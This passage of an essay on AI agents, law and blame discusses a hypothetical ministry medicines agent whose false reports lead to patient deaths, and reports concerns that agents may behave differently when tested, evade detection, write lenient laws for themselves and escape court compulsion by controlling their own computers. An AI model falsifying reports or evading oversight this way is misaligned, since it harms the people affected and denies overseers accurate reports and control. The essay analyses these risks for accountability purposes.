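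Much of the law is written for humans. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Kolt describes two solutions. Lawmakers could adapt these ideas to machines, for example by creating a "reasonable robot" standard or defining intent for algorithms. Or developers could design AI agents not to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it. The medicines agent's false reports would then break the rule if the same reports from a minister would count as fraud. Nobody would have to prove that the agent had a mind or was a moral agent.

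It would be harder to find out whether the agent obeyed. Kolt warns that superintelligent agents might avoid obvious violations while committing others that humans could not easily detect. Current agents can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result. Other AI agents could help with supervision, but this has its own risks, and the ministry would then have to trust the supervisors.

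Obeying the law might not prevent harm either. Billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are each lawful and harmless but disastrous in combination. For example, if a thousand delivery agents all avoided the same slow road, a town might get no medicine even though no agent had decided to abandon the town.

Kolt also expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce laws, including those that apply to themselves. An agent could draft lenient rules for its own transactions, or enforce strict ones laxly. Anthropic has already credited several Claude models with contributing to the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, though it invited them to. Agents might also produce laws that humans could not understand or obey, such as one requiring people to guard against more risks than anyone could monitor. A superintelligent agent could then hold humans to account far more thoroughly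 than they could hold it to account.

Kolt reports that some scholars would give AI agents legal rights and duties, partly to protect humans. Rights such as the right to make contracts could give humans and agents something to gain from dealing with each other. This would help create the conditions in which Hume thought justice was useful. But the agent would still need a reason to accept a court's judgment when it lost. Companies usually obey because otherwise banks will freeze their accounts and police will enter their offices. A court could not compel an agent in these ways if the agent controlled its own computers and did not need human money.

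### Blaming the medicines agent

If the medicines agent has the capacities of a moral agent, the patients' families can blame it because it wronged them. The ministry can blame it for the false reports, and people elsewhere can condemn it on the patients' behalf. None of them needs to be as intelligent as the agent or able to punish it.

The effect of the families' blame would depend largely on the agent. It might explain its decision, compensate them and reveal which of its other reports were false. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness partly means repudiating the attitude one showed. The agent could do that through its later conduct, although the families might never be certain it was sincere.

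If the agent ignored the humans who blamed it, their blame could still affect other humans. Governments could warn one another not to trust its reports, and the inquiry could record that the patients died through wrongdoing rather than misfortune. A court may achieve little more when it convicts a fugitive in his absence, but his escape does not make him less guilty.

If the agent lacks these capacities, the families would be wrong to blame it, even if stopping it was urgent. Whether or not the agent is responsible, they could blame the developers and governments, who can lose office or pay damages, for giving it so much power without a reliable way to check or overrule it. Before the shortage, the ministry could have sent its own inspectors to count the boxes in the warehouses and discovered the false reports without knowing anything about the agent's mind.
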